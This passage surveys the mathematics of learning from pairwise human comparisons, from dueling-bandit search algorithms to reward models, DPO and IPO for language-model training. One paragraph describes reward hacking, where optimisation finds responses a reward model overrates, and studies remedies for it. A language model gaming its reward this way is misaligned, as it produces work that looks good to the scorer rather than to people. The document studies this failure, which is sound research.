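The last two columns follow from Saha and colleagues' rates. About ε^(−4p) comparisons are enough to find an option whose utility is within ε of the best if the utility is smooth and concave, and about ε^(−2p) are enough if it is also strongly concave. They measure success by utility rather than by preference gaps, which the learner observes, because a small preference gap is easier to achieve. When small differences in utility go unnoticed, an option can have a tiny preference gap and still fall considerably short of the best utility.

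Their algorithm compares two options on opposite sides of the current one, w + γv and w − γv, and moves a fixed distance towards the winner. A rough calculation explains the exponents. If a concave utility is still ε below its peak, its slope must be at least of order ε, because otherwise it couldn't rise by ε within the permitted set. The proof also keeps the probing distance of order ε, so that the effect of curvature doesn't outweigh that of the slope. The utility gap between the two probes is then of order ε², and the preference gap is of order ε^(2p). Detecting a preference gap of that size takes about 1/(ε^(2p))² = ε^(−4p) comparisons. Under strong concavity, the slope at a shortfall of ε is at least of order √ε, and the probes can be √ε apart. The utility gap is then of order ε, so detecting the preference takes about ε^(−2p) comparisons.

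The algorithm doesn't require ρ, but its step sizes depend on p, c and the interval on which the condition holds. For the linear and logistic functions, Saha and colleagues improve the rate for smooth utilities to ε^(−3), so halving the error takes 8 times as many comparisons instead of 16. They note that the rate under strong concavity matches a 2012 lower bound by Jamieson and colleagues, so it can't be improved in the worst case. Without strong concavity, the guarantee is that at least one of the options visited is good, on average, but it doesn't extend to identifying which one. That would take more comparisons between nearly equal options.

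Comparing two options with a third can sometimes avoid the flat part of the curve. With p = 3, an option with utility 0.6 beats one with utility 0.5 in only 50.05% of direct comparisons. Against a weaker option with utility 0, however, they win 61% and 56% of the time. About 1,300 comparisons with the weaker option would be enough to order them, instead of 2.7 million direct ones. In the logistic case, by contrast, comparing good options with a weak one hides the differences between them. The method has to assume that ρ keeps rising at larger gaps, but Saha and colleagues' condition restricts the slope only near zero.

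### When the better option always wins

At the other extreme, the judge makes no mistakes, so ρ has no finite Γ. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2021) study this case, known as sign feedback, in *Dueling Convex Optimization*. The number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε for smooth concave utilities, but only as log(1/ε) if they are also strongly concave.

Suppose a slider runs from 0 to 1 and has a single best setting. The learner asks a person to compare two settings, one just below the midpoint and one just above it. The preferred setting is in the half that contains the best one, and each further comparison halves the interval again, as in Ge and colleagues' search for feature weights. After 20 answers, the learner knows the best setting to within about a millionth.

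Finding the better option therefore doesn't require an upper slope bound. Concavity ensures there is only one peak, so the result of one comparison rules out half the slider. Γ was essential for a different task, estimating the win rate of a whole region from a random sample.

Γ also matters for measuring regret. With a judge who never errs, every option short of the best has a preference gap of 0.5, so a nearly optimal option adds as much regret as a terrible one. On a continuous slider, the learner may never hit the peak exactly, and regret could then grow by 1 in every round even though the utility lost is negligible. An upper slope bound ensures that nearly optimal options add little regret.

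### Searching when there may be several peaks

If the utility is not concave, hill climbing can stop at a local maximum instead of the best option. Sharma and colleagues assume only that the utility is Lipschitz and that the slope of ρ is bounded above and below. Their algorithm, ARC-DUELLI, divides the options into cubes and discards those that appear not to contain the best one.

In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner can compare the cubes' average payoffs directly. A win rate, however, depends on the opponent, so a cube that wins 60% of its comparisons against a poor opponent may be worse than one that wins 45% against a good opponent. ARC-DUELLI therefore uses one reference option as the opponent for every cube in a round.

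Let the options fill the unit cube in d dimensions, and let the distance between two options be their largest coordinate difference. The cubes at depth h have width w_h = 2^(1−h), so 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The first reference is a random option, and the initial benchmark is a preference gap of zero. Round m then goes as follows:

1. Start with the whole space. At each cube, draw 16 ln(T/δ)/w_h² options at random and compare each once with the reference. The share of wins minus one half is the cube's estimated preference gap.
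2. If the depth is less than m and the estimate falls short of the benchmark by more than 2w_h(1 + Γ), discard the cube. Otherwise split it into 2^d smaller cubes and test those.
3. At depth m, stop splitting and remember the cube with the highest estimate.
4. Choose the next reference at random from the options sampled in that best cube. Then draw a fresh sample from the cube, compare it with the new reference, and use the result as the next round's benchmark.

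Each round starts again from the whole space, with a better reference and one more level of detail. The algorithm discards almost everything else, so it needs very little memory.

The discarding rule follows from the error bound for regions. With the sample size in step 1, each cube's estimate is very likely to be within w_h(1 + Γ) of the true preference gap of every option in the cube. The benchmark has at most the same error, and no option in the cube it describes can do better against the reference than x*. The estimate for any cube containing x* can therefore fall short of the benchmark by at most twice this error, 2w_h(1 + Γ), so the rule keeps the cube.

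For the same reason, the new reference gets its own benchmark in step 4. The best cube's old estimate came from comparisons with the old reference, so comparing it with estimates against the new one would bring back the original problem.

The rule for discarding needs only Γ. The lower slope bound comes in when Sharma and colleagues show that the surviving cubes are good. By their relaxed triangle inequality, every option in a surviving cube has a preference gap to x* of at most 2Kw_h, where

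K = κ(2κ + 4)(1 + Γ).

### The regret exponent

How fast the regret grows depends on how many options are nearly optimal, which the zooming dimension q measures. It is defined so that, for every ε, a constant times ε^(−q) balls of radius ε are enough to cover all the options whose preference gap to x* is at most ε.

Around a sharp peak in two dimensions, the options within ε of the best form a patch whose width is proportional to ε. A fixed number of balls covers it, so q = 0. Around a rounded, quadratic peak, the patch is about √ε wide. Covering it takes about (√ε/ε)² = 1/ε balls, so q = 1.

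At width w, then, about w^(−q) cubes survive. Each needs about 1/w² comparisons, and each comparison costs regret of order w. Together they cost about w^(−(q+1)). If the learner stops refining at width w and plays the reference from then on, the remaining rounds cost up to about wT. The two are equal when w = T^(−1/(q+2)), and the regret, ignoring logarithms, is then of order

T^((q+1)/(q+2)).

| Utility in two dimensions | q | Growth of regret | Value at T = 100 million |
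|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp peak | 0 | T^(1/2) | 10,000 |
| Quadratic peak, or a ring of best options | 1 | T^(2/3) | 215,000 |
| Flatter, cubic peak | 4/3 | T^(7/10) | 398,000 |
| Square plateau of best options | 2 | T^(3/4) | 1,000,000 |

The bound gives the worst rate for the plateau, even though the plateau is the easiest target to find and every option on it has zero regret. The bound is pessimistic there because the definition counts these optimal options among those the search may have to sort through.

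The table leaves out the constants, which depend on κ. With logistic choices and utility gaps up to 1, κ is 1.3 and K is about 10. The guarantee for surviving cubes then rules nothing out until the cubes are narrower than about 1/90, because no preference gap in this setting can exceed 0.23. If utility gaps could reach 5, κ would be 38 and K about 3,800. The regret bound also contains the factor K(8K + 2)^d/(2K)^q, which is about 75,000 for a sharp peak in two dimensions with κ = 1.3. The product of this factor and √T exceeds the largest possible regret even at 100 million rounds. The theorem therefore describes how regret eventually grows but gives little idea of its size in any search people are likely to run.

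Sharma and colleagues show that the exponent can't be improved when ρ is linear. Their argument runs in the opposite direction to Ailon and colleagues' reduction, by turning a dueling algorithm into an ordinary bandit algorithm. Suppose each option x pays 1 with probability μ(x) and otherwise nothing. To simulate a duel, try both options once, declare the one with the higher payoff the winner, and toss a coin if they tie. The chance that x wins is

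μ(x)(1 − μ(y)) + (1/2)(μ(x)μ(y) + (1 − μ(x))(1 − μ(y))) = (1 + μ(x) − μ(y))/2,

which is exactly the linear model. The ordinary bandit's regret is twice the dueling regret, since a preference gap is half the difference in payoff. A dueling algorithm with a better exponent would therefore break a known lower bound for ordinary Lipschitz bandits. But κ is 1 for a linear ρ, so this argument can't show how much regret a flatter curve makes unavoidable.

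### The ARC-DUELLI experiment

The main experiment simulated 100 million comparisons between options in a square, with logistic choices, and was repeated 50 times. The utility had a single peak at (0.3, 0.1), and the researchers deliberately started the reference far from it, at (0.9, 0.9). In every run the reference moved close to the peak. Its preference gap to the best option fell over several rounds and then levelled off.

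Sharma and colleagues compared ARC-DUELLI's regret with that of one baseline, Interleaved Filter, which works on a finite list of options. In Hilgendorf's description, Interleaved Filter keeps a candidate and compares it with each remaining option in turn. It drops options that are clearly worse and switches to a new candidate when one is clearly better. They ran it on a uniform grid of cubes, and ARC-DUELLI had much lower regret, which they attribute to zooming in on promising cubes.

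The published constants make that explanation doubtful. The utilities in this test span only about 0.6, so the win rates of two cubes against the same reference differ by at most about 15 percentage points. With Γ = 1/4, the algorithm discards a cube of width 1/16 only if it falls short by 15.6 points. It could not discard a narrower cube until the seventh round, and the sixth round alone would take more than 300 million comparisons. With these constants, the algorithm would have exhausted its budget without discarding anything. Either the experiment used smaller constants, or the algorithm's advantage comes from something other than zooming. One possible source is that Interleaved Filter treats neighbouring cubes as unrelated options and uses many comparisons to separate near-ties.

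Further tests varied the starting point, the transfer function and the shape of the utility, including one with two peaks of almost equal height. The reference again approached the best options. The algorithm completed fewer rounds in three and four dimensions. In four dimensions there are 4,096 cubes of width 1/8, and sampling them all would take about 90 million comparisons.

All of these tests used synthetic utilities that met the assumptions, so they can't show how the method would perform on real choices. The algorithm must also be given Γ for its discarding rule and the zooming dimension to set its number of rounds. The zooming dimension depends on the utilities near the best option, which a learner rarely knows before finding that option. Sharma and colleagues leave open how to do without the zooming dimension and how to handle transfer functions whose slope vanishes.

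## Training reward models on human comparisons

The search methods above require a person to compare every pair they try. A language model in training produces far more responses than people could read, so developers usually collect a fixed set of comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score later responses. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

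### From comparisons to a trained system

The process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) and Zhang and colleagues describe the usual steps:

1. Give the model a prompt x and sample two responses.
2. Show both to a person and record which one they prefer. Call the preferred response y_w and the other y_l.
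3. Copy the language model and add a linear layer that turns its final internal state into one number, the reward r(x, y). Train this network to minimise the average of −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. Train the original model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

Reward models are trained on much sparser data than older uses of the Bradley–Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* contrasts these data with a chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. That is far too few to estimate a separate utility for each response, so reward modelling depends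 on parameters shared by all responses.

For the last step, write π(y) for the probability that the model gives response y to a certain prompt, and π_ref(y) for the same probability at the start of training. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y)(r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))),

which is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible π is

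π*(y) = π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective. The objective becomes β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*.

Training therefore multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) move towards π* by repeatedly sampling responses and making those with high scores more likely. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated both the reward model and the language model about once a week with new comparisons.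 They found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

A simpler alternative, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged. It draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The KL divergence of the distribution of kept responses from the original model is usually taken as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5 when n = 400.

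PPO and best-of-n sampling can both find responses that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues trained small reward models on one preference dataset, optimised against them on prompts from another, and scored the results with a larger "gold" reward model. One existing remedy raised the gold score under PPO, but under best-of-n the score fell as n grew. Another, which separates quality from length, did the reverse. Zhang and colleagues' own method adds a second set of outputs, trained on ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity, and it beat the alternatives in both settings. The gold model is itself trained, so these results don't directly measure what people would prefer.

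### One gradient step

Let d be the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the other. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient of the loss for one comparison as

(σ(d) − 1)∇d,

where ∇d is the direction in parameter space that increases d fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises d, by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(d). This weight is the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person didn't make.

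Suppose a reward has two features, with weights of −1 and 2. The preferred response has features (0.6, 0.2) and the other has (0.2, 0.5), so the feature difference is (0.4, −0.3) and the reward gap d is −1 × 0.4 + 2 × (−0.3) = −1. The model assigns the observed choice a probability of 27%, so the comparison has a weight of 0.73 in the update. With a step size of 1, the feature weights change by 0.73 × (0.4, −0.3), to about −0.71 and 1.78. This raises the gap to −0.82 and the predicted probability to 31%. If the model had already ranked the pair correctly with a gap of 1, the comparison's weight would have been 0.27, and with a gap of 5 it would have been 0.007.

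This weighting is how ρ turns frequencies into gaps. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. Their choices push the gap d up by 0.7(1 − σ(d)), while the other 30% push it down by 0.3σ(d). These balance when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives a gap of 0.85. With a probit transfer function, the gap would be 0.52. If only one person sees the pair, nothing pushes the gap down, so it keeps growing until other comparisons or the end of training stop it.

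The step also depends on ∇d. In the example, the gap moved by 0.73 × 0.25, where 0.25 is the squared length of the feature difference. With the same prediction error but a feature difference a tenth as long, it would have moved a hundredth as far. Xie and colleagues argue that this makes updates too small for the comparisons that need the most attention, such as two nearly identical pieces of code, one of which contains a fatal mistake. On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs, they found the smallest feature distances and the weakest updates in the reasoning category.

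Their remedy divides each comparison's weight by the distance between the two responses' final representations, relative to a running average. They tried it with two language models and two datasets. Accuracy rose by 3 to 8 percentage points on reasoning pairs and by 1.2 to 1.7 points on average, though it fell slightly in some other categories. The new weights don't depend on which response won, so the effect is as if people had compared similar responses more often. If the network can represent the true rewards and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reweighting doesn't change the best fit with unlimited data.

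### Direct Preference Optimization

The formula for π* links rewards and probabilities in both directions. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this link to train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out, begins by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

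Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the gap between two of them. This is fortunate, because computing Z would mean adding up over every possible response. Replacing π* with the model in training, π, and putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(β ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) minimises the average of −ln of this probability. The transfer function is still logistic, but the reward is now β times the change in the language model's log-probability for the response. If β = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, the reward gap is 0.1 × 2 ln 2, or 0.14. The predicted preference is then only 53%, and the comparison keeps a weight of 0.47. A prediction of 73% requires a gap of 1, and therefore the same 22,000-fold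 change in the odds as before.

*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that its method, with almost no tuning, performs similarly to or better than PPO-based methods. It leaves open whether the resulting model handles unfamiliar prompts as well as one trained on an explicit reward. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* cites later work in which the two-stage approach, which trains a separate reward model first, did better. It adds that selecting among responses after training is hard without such a model.

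Dropping the reward model also leaves the policy less constrained. The DPO loss for a pair depends only on the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l), so cutting both probabilities to a tenth and giving the remainder to a response that nobody compared would leave the loss unchanged. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, point out that the loss can therefore have several minimisers, only one of which matches the true reward in the way that KL-penalised training requires. They trace this to the Bradley–Terry model, whose maximum-likelihood estimate isn't always unique. This is a known problem when no chain of comparisons connects some of the options.

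### Allowing for random answers

An early and influential version of RLHF used a different transfer function. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better behaviour. They could also call the clips equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they couldn't compare them, which removed the pair from the data. The model assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because the chance of a slip doesn't vanish even when one clip is far better. Half of the random answers favour each clip, so

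ρ(z) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(z).

Preference probabilities can't go above 95% or below 5%. The steepest slope falls by 10%, from 0.25 to Γ = 0.225, and the lower slope bound λ falls by the same percentage, so the slope ratio κ doesn't change. But large gaps become much harder to measure because the noise no longer fades as the gap grows. Estimating a gap of 5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 148,000 comparisons instead of 15,000.

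The correction also changes how strongly each comparison pulls on the reward model:

| Current gap d | Weight, logistic | Weight, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Under the plain logistic function, the more an annotator's answer contradicts the model, the larger its gradient. With the correction, the gradient peaks at a gap of about −1.5 and shrinks as the gap becomes more negative, because an answer that strongly contradicts the model is probably a mistake. This protects the fit from careless annotators, but it can also slow learning if the model is badly wrong, since the answers that would correct it get less weight.

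The 10% figure was an assumption. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the choice, and estimates the share of random answers from the data instead. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, flips each answer with a fixed probability. Flipping 5% of answers is equivalent to making 10% of them random. The Bradley–Terry loss that Xie and colleagues describe as standard for language models doesn't correct for random answers. If annotators choose the wrong answer 5% of the time, a reward model trained with that loss cannot learn a reward gap larger than ln 19, about 2.9, from any pair that enough people have judged.

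### Evidence for the logistic shape

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* applies the earlier derivation from noise to human annotators, replacing random errors with personal biases. Each annotator always picks the response for which the true reward plus their own bias is higher, so the randomness comes from which annotator answers. The transfer function is logistic if the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, but nothing about annotation favours that distribution over the normal one, which gives the probit model.

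To test a reward model's calibration, researchers often group new comparisons by predicted probability and check how often people agree with the predictions. If the model is well calibrated, people will choose the predicted winner in 80% of the pairs where it gives that winner an 80% chance. Bai and colleagues analyzed calibration in their 2022 study.

Good calibration would support the model's predictions, but it is weak evidence that the transfer function is logistic. A network can adjust its rewards to fit either curve, so a logistic and a probit reward model can assign different reward gaps to a pair and still predict the same percentage. The shape can be tested only when the same responses appear in several comparisons, because the gaps must then add up, and most preference datasets compare each response once. A model can also be well calibrated because its errors cancel out. For example,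 a model that predicts 70% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the true rate is 90% for half of the pairs and 50% for the other half.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls Bradley–Terry rewards uncalibrated in a different sense. Their zero is arbitrary, so they can't show whether a response is acceptable. The paper's method gives each response a probability distribution over a scale of ratings. The probability that x beats y is then the probability that a rating drawn for x exceeds one drawn for y. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with continuous scores and Gumbel distributions of equal spread. The general version can describe a response that some annotators love and others hate, which a single number can't.

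Reward models can also learn from how strongly people prefer one response. A single choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups comparisons so that some signal of strength is trustworthy within each group. One such signal is a single annotator's response times, since quick answers often indicate clear preferences. The method then ranks the comparisons in each group from strongest to weakest and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom.

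The reward model learns to reproduce this ranking. At each place in the ranking, the probability that a comparison with gap s comes next is e^s divided by the sum of e^gap over the remaining comparisons. For a group with one comparison, this probability is e^s/(e^s + 1), as in the Bradley–Terry model. With two comparisons, gaps of 1.7 and 0.5 give the observed ranking a probability of 42%, while two equal gaps of 1.1 give it 32%. The loss is therefore lower when the sizes of the gaps are in the right order, as well as when their signs are right.

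In simulations the method matched the Bradley–Terry model's results with 61% to 83% of the data. The researchers then used MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of language-model responses. They tried three signals of strength and tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench:

- Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley–Terry baseline, and matched its final accuracy with about 30% fewer pairs.
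- Annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
- Response times did poorly, perhaps because annotators were also filling in other ratings and justifications.

Agreement among annotators depends closely on the preference probability. If 70% of people prefer a response, four annotators are unanimous 25% of the time, and if 95% do, they are unanimous 81% of the time. The Bradley–Terry baseline had no information about preference strength, but fitting the model to all four votes separately would have supplied some. The gain therefore shows that single choices don't determine reward gaps well, but it isn't evidence that the logistic curve is wrong.

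Xie and colleagues' results also suggest that strength labels are easy to misuse. When they added a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss to reflect how much better the preferred response is, average accuracy on RewardBench fell by about one point for both language models. They suspect overfitting to noisy margins.

### When the right order is enough

Some uses of a reward model don't depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. Best-of-n sampling keeps the response with the highest reward, so replacing every reward r with e^r would not change its choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* (published at a 2025 conference as *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*) concludes that a reward model only needs to put responses in the correct order, a property it calls order consistency.

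If annotators choose the better response more than half of the time, and more often as the gap in quality grows, then the rule that agrees with them most often is the one that picks the better response in every pair. This holds whatever the exact relationship between the gap and how often they choose the better response. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximising agreement is therefore enough to learn that rule.

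The paper's formal guarantee for imperfect models is much weaker than this suggests. With both error parameters set to 0.05, it requires the model to agree with at least 99.75% of annotations and annotators to be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. Even then, it guarantees only that the model orders at least 75% of pairs correctly, minus the share of pairs on which annotators fall short of 97%. The guarantee doesn't cover the paper's experiments, where the simulated annotators were wrong on 5% to 38% of pairs.

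The practical proposal is to split each comparison into two records, label the winner 1 and the loser 0, and train any ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. In effect, the classifier estimates how often a response beats its rivals, which is the Borda score from earlier sections.

The researchers compared this with the Bradley–Terry loss in more than 12,000 experiments, using six language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models served as annotators with adjustable noise, and the researchers used the learned rewards to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers' performance fell less as the noise increased, and they generally did better than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

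We can learn little from these experiments about the shape of ρ, because the simulated annotators followed a logistic curve. The Bradley–Terry model performed worse even though it had the correct transfer function, which suggests that the methods differ in how they handle noise in finite samples. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so the experiments couldn't have detected any harm from errors in the sizes of the gaps between them.

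The paper also tests comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators make many mistakes. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes the labels more accurate on average under the paper's assumptions. In the experiments, these comparisons improved the reward models substantially, especially when responses to the same prompt were alike. But the annotators were simulated, and people may find it much harder to rate a poem and a proof on one scale. In principle, KL-penalised training doesn't need a scale shared across prompts, because adding a constant to every reward for one prompt changes the normalising constant Z but not the optimal policy π*.

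The gaps between rewards for responses to the same prompt matter, and a classifier can distort them even when it ranks the responses correctly. Suppose choices are logistic and a response's rivals have utility −2 or 2 with equal probability. Responses with utilities 0, 1 and 2 then win 50%, 61% and 74% of the time. The classifier's rewards are the log-odds of these win rates, 0, 0.45 and 1.05, so the two gaps shrink from 1 each to 0.45 and 0.60.

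If the three responses start out equally likely and β = 1, training on the true utilities would give them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Training on the classifier's rewards gives 18%, 29% and 53%. Lowering β to about 0.5 would correct most of the difference, because halving all the reward gaps has the same effect as doubling β. No choice of β corrects it exactly, which is why Hong and colleagues require the learned reward to be linear in the true one.

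Uneven gaps can reverse a decision. Suppose one style of answering always has utility 1.1, while a bolder style has utility 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the model can't tell in advance which it will be. The cautious style has the higher average utility, 1.1 to 1.0, but the bold style has the higher average reward under the classifier, 0.53 to 0.50. Kaufmann and colleagues give the same reason for learning preference strength, since choosing between a gamble and a safe option depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Correct order is enough for picking the best of several finished responses, but training a system to maximise its average reward also requires approximately correct gaps.

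### Comparisons beside other training signals

For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers can train on the result instead of on human comparisons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such checks don't extend to tasks like role-play or comforting a friend. It uses a generative reward model for these tasks, a language model that reads two responses, writes a critique of them and names the better one.

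Human comparisons now help to train these judges. According to Wang and colleagues, the standard method is reinforcement learning that rewards the judge when its verdict matches the human label. This method has no transfer function. A judge that is 51% confident that response A is better gives the same verdict as one that is 99% confident and earns the same reward, so the training signal contains which response is better but not by how much.

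A judge can also be right by luck, since there are only two possible verdicts. Wang and colleagues compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that many correct verdicts came with flawed reasons. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. These figures are approximate because another language model compared the critiques, after a check on 49 examples. Rewarding the judge for critiques that resemble human ones, as well as for correct verdicts, made its verdicts more accurate.

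Scalar reward models, which output a single number, remain in use because they are flexible and need little computation. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 evaluations, whereas a judge that compares every pair needs 4,950. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that generative judges often struggle to beat scalar models when computing power is limited. In its results, a 27-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model from DeepSeek scored highest of the listed models on one preference benchmark and nearly lowest on another.

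The same paper also combines comparisons with coarse grades, labeling some responses "good", "normal" or "bad". These labels give the scores fixed reference points, which comparisons alone do not provide. They changed accuracy in choosing between responses only slightly, from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.7 across four model sizes.

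## Near-certain preferences and large reward gaps

Under the logistic transfer function, a response that is 7 units better than another wins 99.91% of their comparisons, and one that is 12 units better wins 99.9994%. If we run 1,000 comparisons, the 7-unit response has a 40% chance of winning them all, and the 12-unit response almost certainly will. Winning all 1,000 is therefore only weak evidence that the gap is 12 units rather than 7. The curve flattens at large gaps, which is known as saturation. Saturation makes these gaps hard to measure, as the falling values of λ showed, and also causes trouble in training.

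### When every comparison goes one way

Suppose A wins w of its n comparisons with B, and no other data involve either response. The best-fitting logistic gap is ln(w/(n − w)), which is 4.6 for 99 wins in 100 and 6.9 for 999 in 1,000. If A wins all n, the loss at a gap of z is n ln(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps falling as z grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

People can unanimously choose A even when the underlying preference is moderate. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen people will all choose it 51% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one judgement per pair, so every pair in them is unanimous.

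Shared parameters often keep the gaps finite, because comparisons of different responses favour conflicting changes to the same weights. But if some set of weights in a linear reward model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling those weights always lowers the loss, so again there is no finite best fit. A network large enough to memorise its training pairs has the same problem.

Under gradient descent, the gap grows toward infinity slowly because the gradient shrinks as the gap grows. If each step increases the gap z by 1 − σ(z), starting from zero, the gap is about 4.6 after 100 steps and 9.2 after 10,000. The fitted gap therefore depends on both people's preferences and when training stops.

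### How the drift penalty loses its force

In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the reward gap is β times the change in the log-odds between two responses. An infinite gap therefore requires an infinite change in the log-odds, however large β is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the penalty for drifting from the original model weakens as preferences become more certain. When a preference is certain, the optimal model never gives the losing response.

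They trace the problem to what training maximises. Let y be a response from the model in training and y′ a response from some fixed distribution μ. Their general objective is

average of Ψ(P(y, y′)) − β × (KL divergence from the original model),

where Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing the log-odds, Ψ(q) = ln(q/(1 − q)), gives the same optimal model as DPO and standard RLHF. On that scale, raising a preference from 99% to 99.63% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 73%. The log-odds also have no upper limit, so they can outweigh any penalty.

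Standard RLHF has the same optimum but is less likely to reach it in practice. Azar and colleagues observe that the separate reward model usually underfits, partly because developers regularise it, so the reward gaps stay finite and the penalty still works. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

### Identity Preference Optimization

Azar and colleagues propose the simplest bounded choice, Ψ(q) = q, and call the method Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). The reward of a response becomes W(y), its chance of beating a random response from μ. This is a Borda score with μ as the pool of rivals. The optimal model is

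π*(y) = π_ref(y)e^(W(y)/β)/Z.

Since W lies between 0 and 1, training can't multiply the odds between two responses by more than e^(1/β).

When A and B are the only responses and are equally likely under both μ and the original model, W(A) − W(B) equals P(A, B) − 1/2. IPO therefore changes the log-odds of A over B by this preference gap divided by β, while DPO changes them by the utility gap divided by β. Near a tie, the logistic utility gap is about four times the preference gap, so IPO needs a quarter of DPO's β for a fair comparison. The table shows how often the optimal model gives A.

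| People who prefer A | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.25 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 51% | 51% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 53% | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 88% | 61% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99.99% | 88% | 72% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% | 55% |

IPO doesn't need to estimate W. Write h for the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the winner over the loser. The method uses each comparison twice, once in each order. With the winner named first, the target for h is 1/β, and with the loser named first it is 0. The best compromise is halfway, so the loss is

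(h − 1/(2β))².

DPO's loss, ln(1 + e^(−βh)), keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's loss starts to rise once h passes 1/(2β). The proof that these targets recover the correct differences in W assumes that both responses are drawn independently from μ. The optimum is unique only if μ covers every response the original model can give.

The paper's experiments are toy problems with three or four responses and no prompts. In one, A beat B, B beat C and A beat C, once each. After training, the DPO model always produced A for every β tested, while the IPO model stayed close to the original model when β was large. With β = 1 and a uniform original model, the model that minimizes the IPO loss produces A 45% of the time, B 32% and C 23%.

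Another test included a response that never wins, as often happens when a dataset has few comparisons for each of many responses. Azar and colleagues report that DPO cut this response's probability to zero for every β, while IPO lowered it to zero only gradually as β fell. The printed dataset contains no comparisons with this response. Without any, neither loss would change its log-odds against the others, so the dataset they used presumably included at least one comparison that it lost.

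In the last test, response 4 beat each of the others 75% of the time. Response 1 beat response 2 99% of the time but lost to responses 3 and 4 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, IPO favoured response 4 and DPO favoured response 1. The paper attributes this difference to the lopsided 99%, which is puzzling because a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score if all pairs are equally common, and response 4 scores 75% to response 1's 50%. A fully trained DPO model should also have favoured response 4, so the difference may come from how the researchers sampled pairs or how long they trained.

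Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. The theoretical analysis in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO, like DPO, constrains only the ratio between two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can fall far below their original values.

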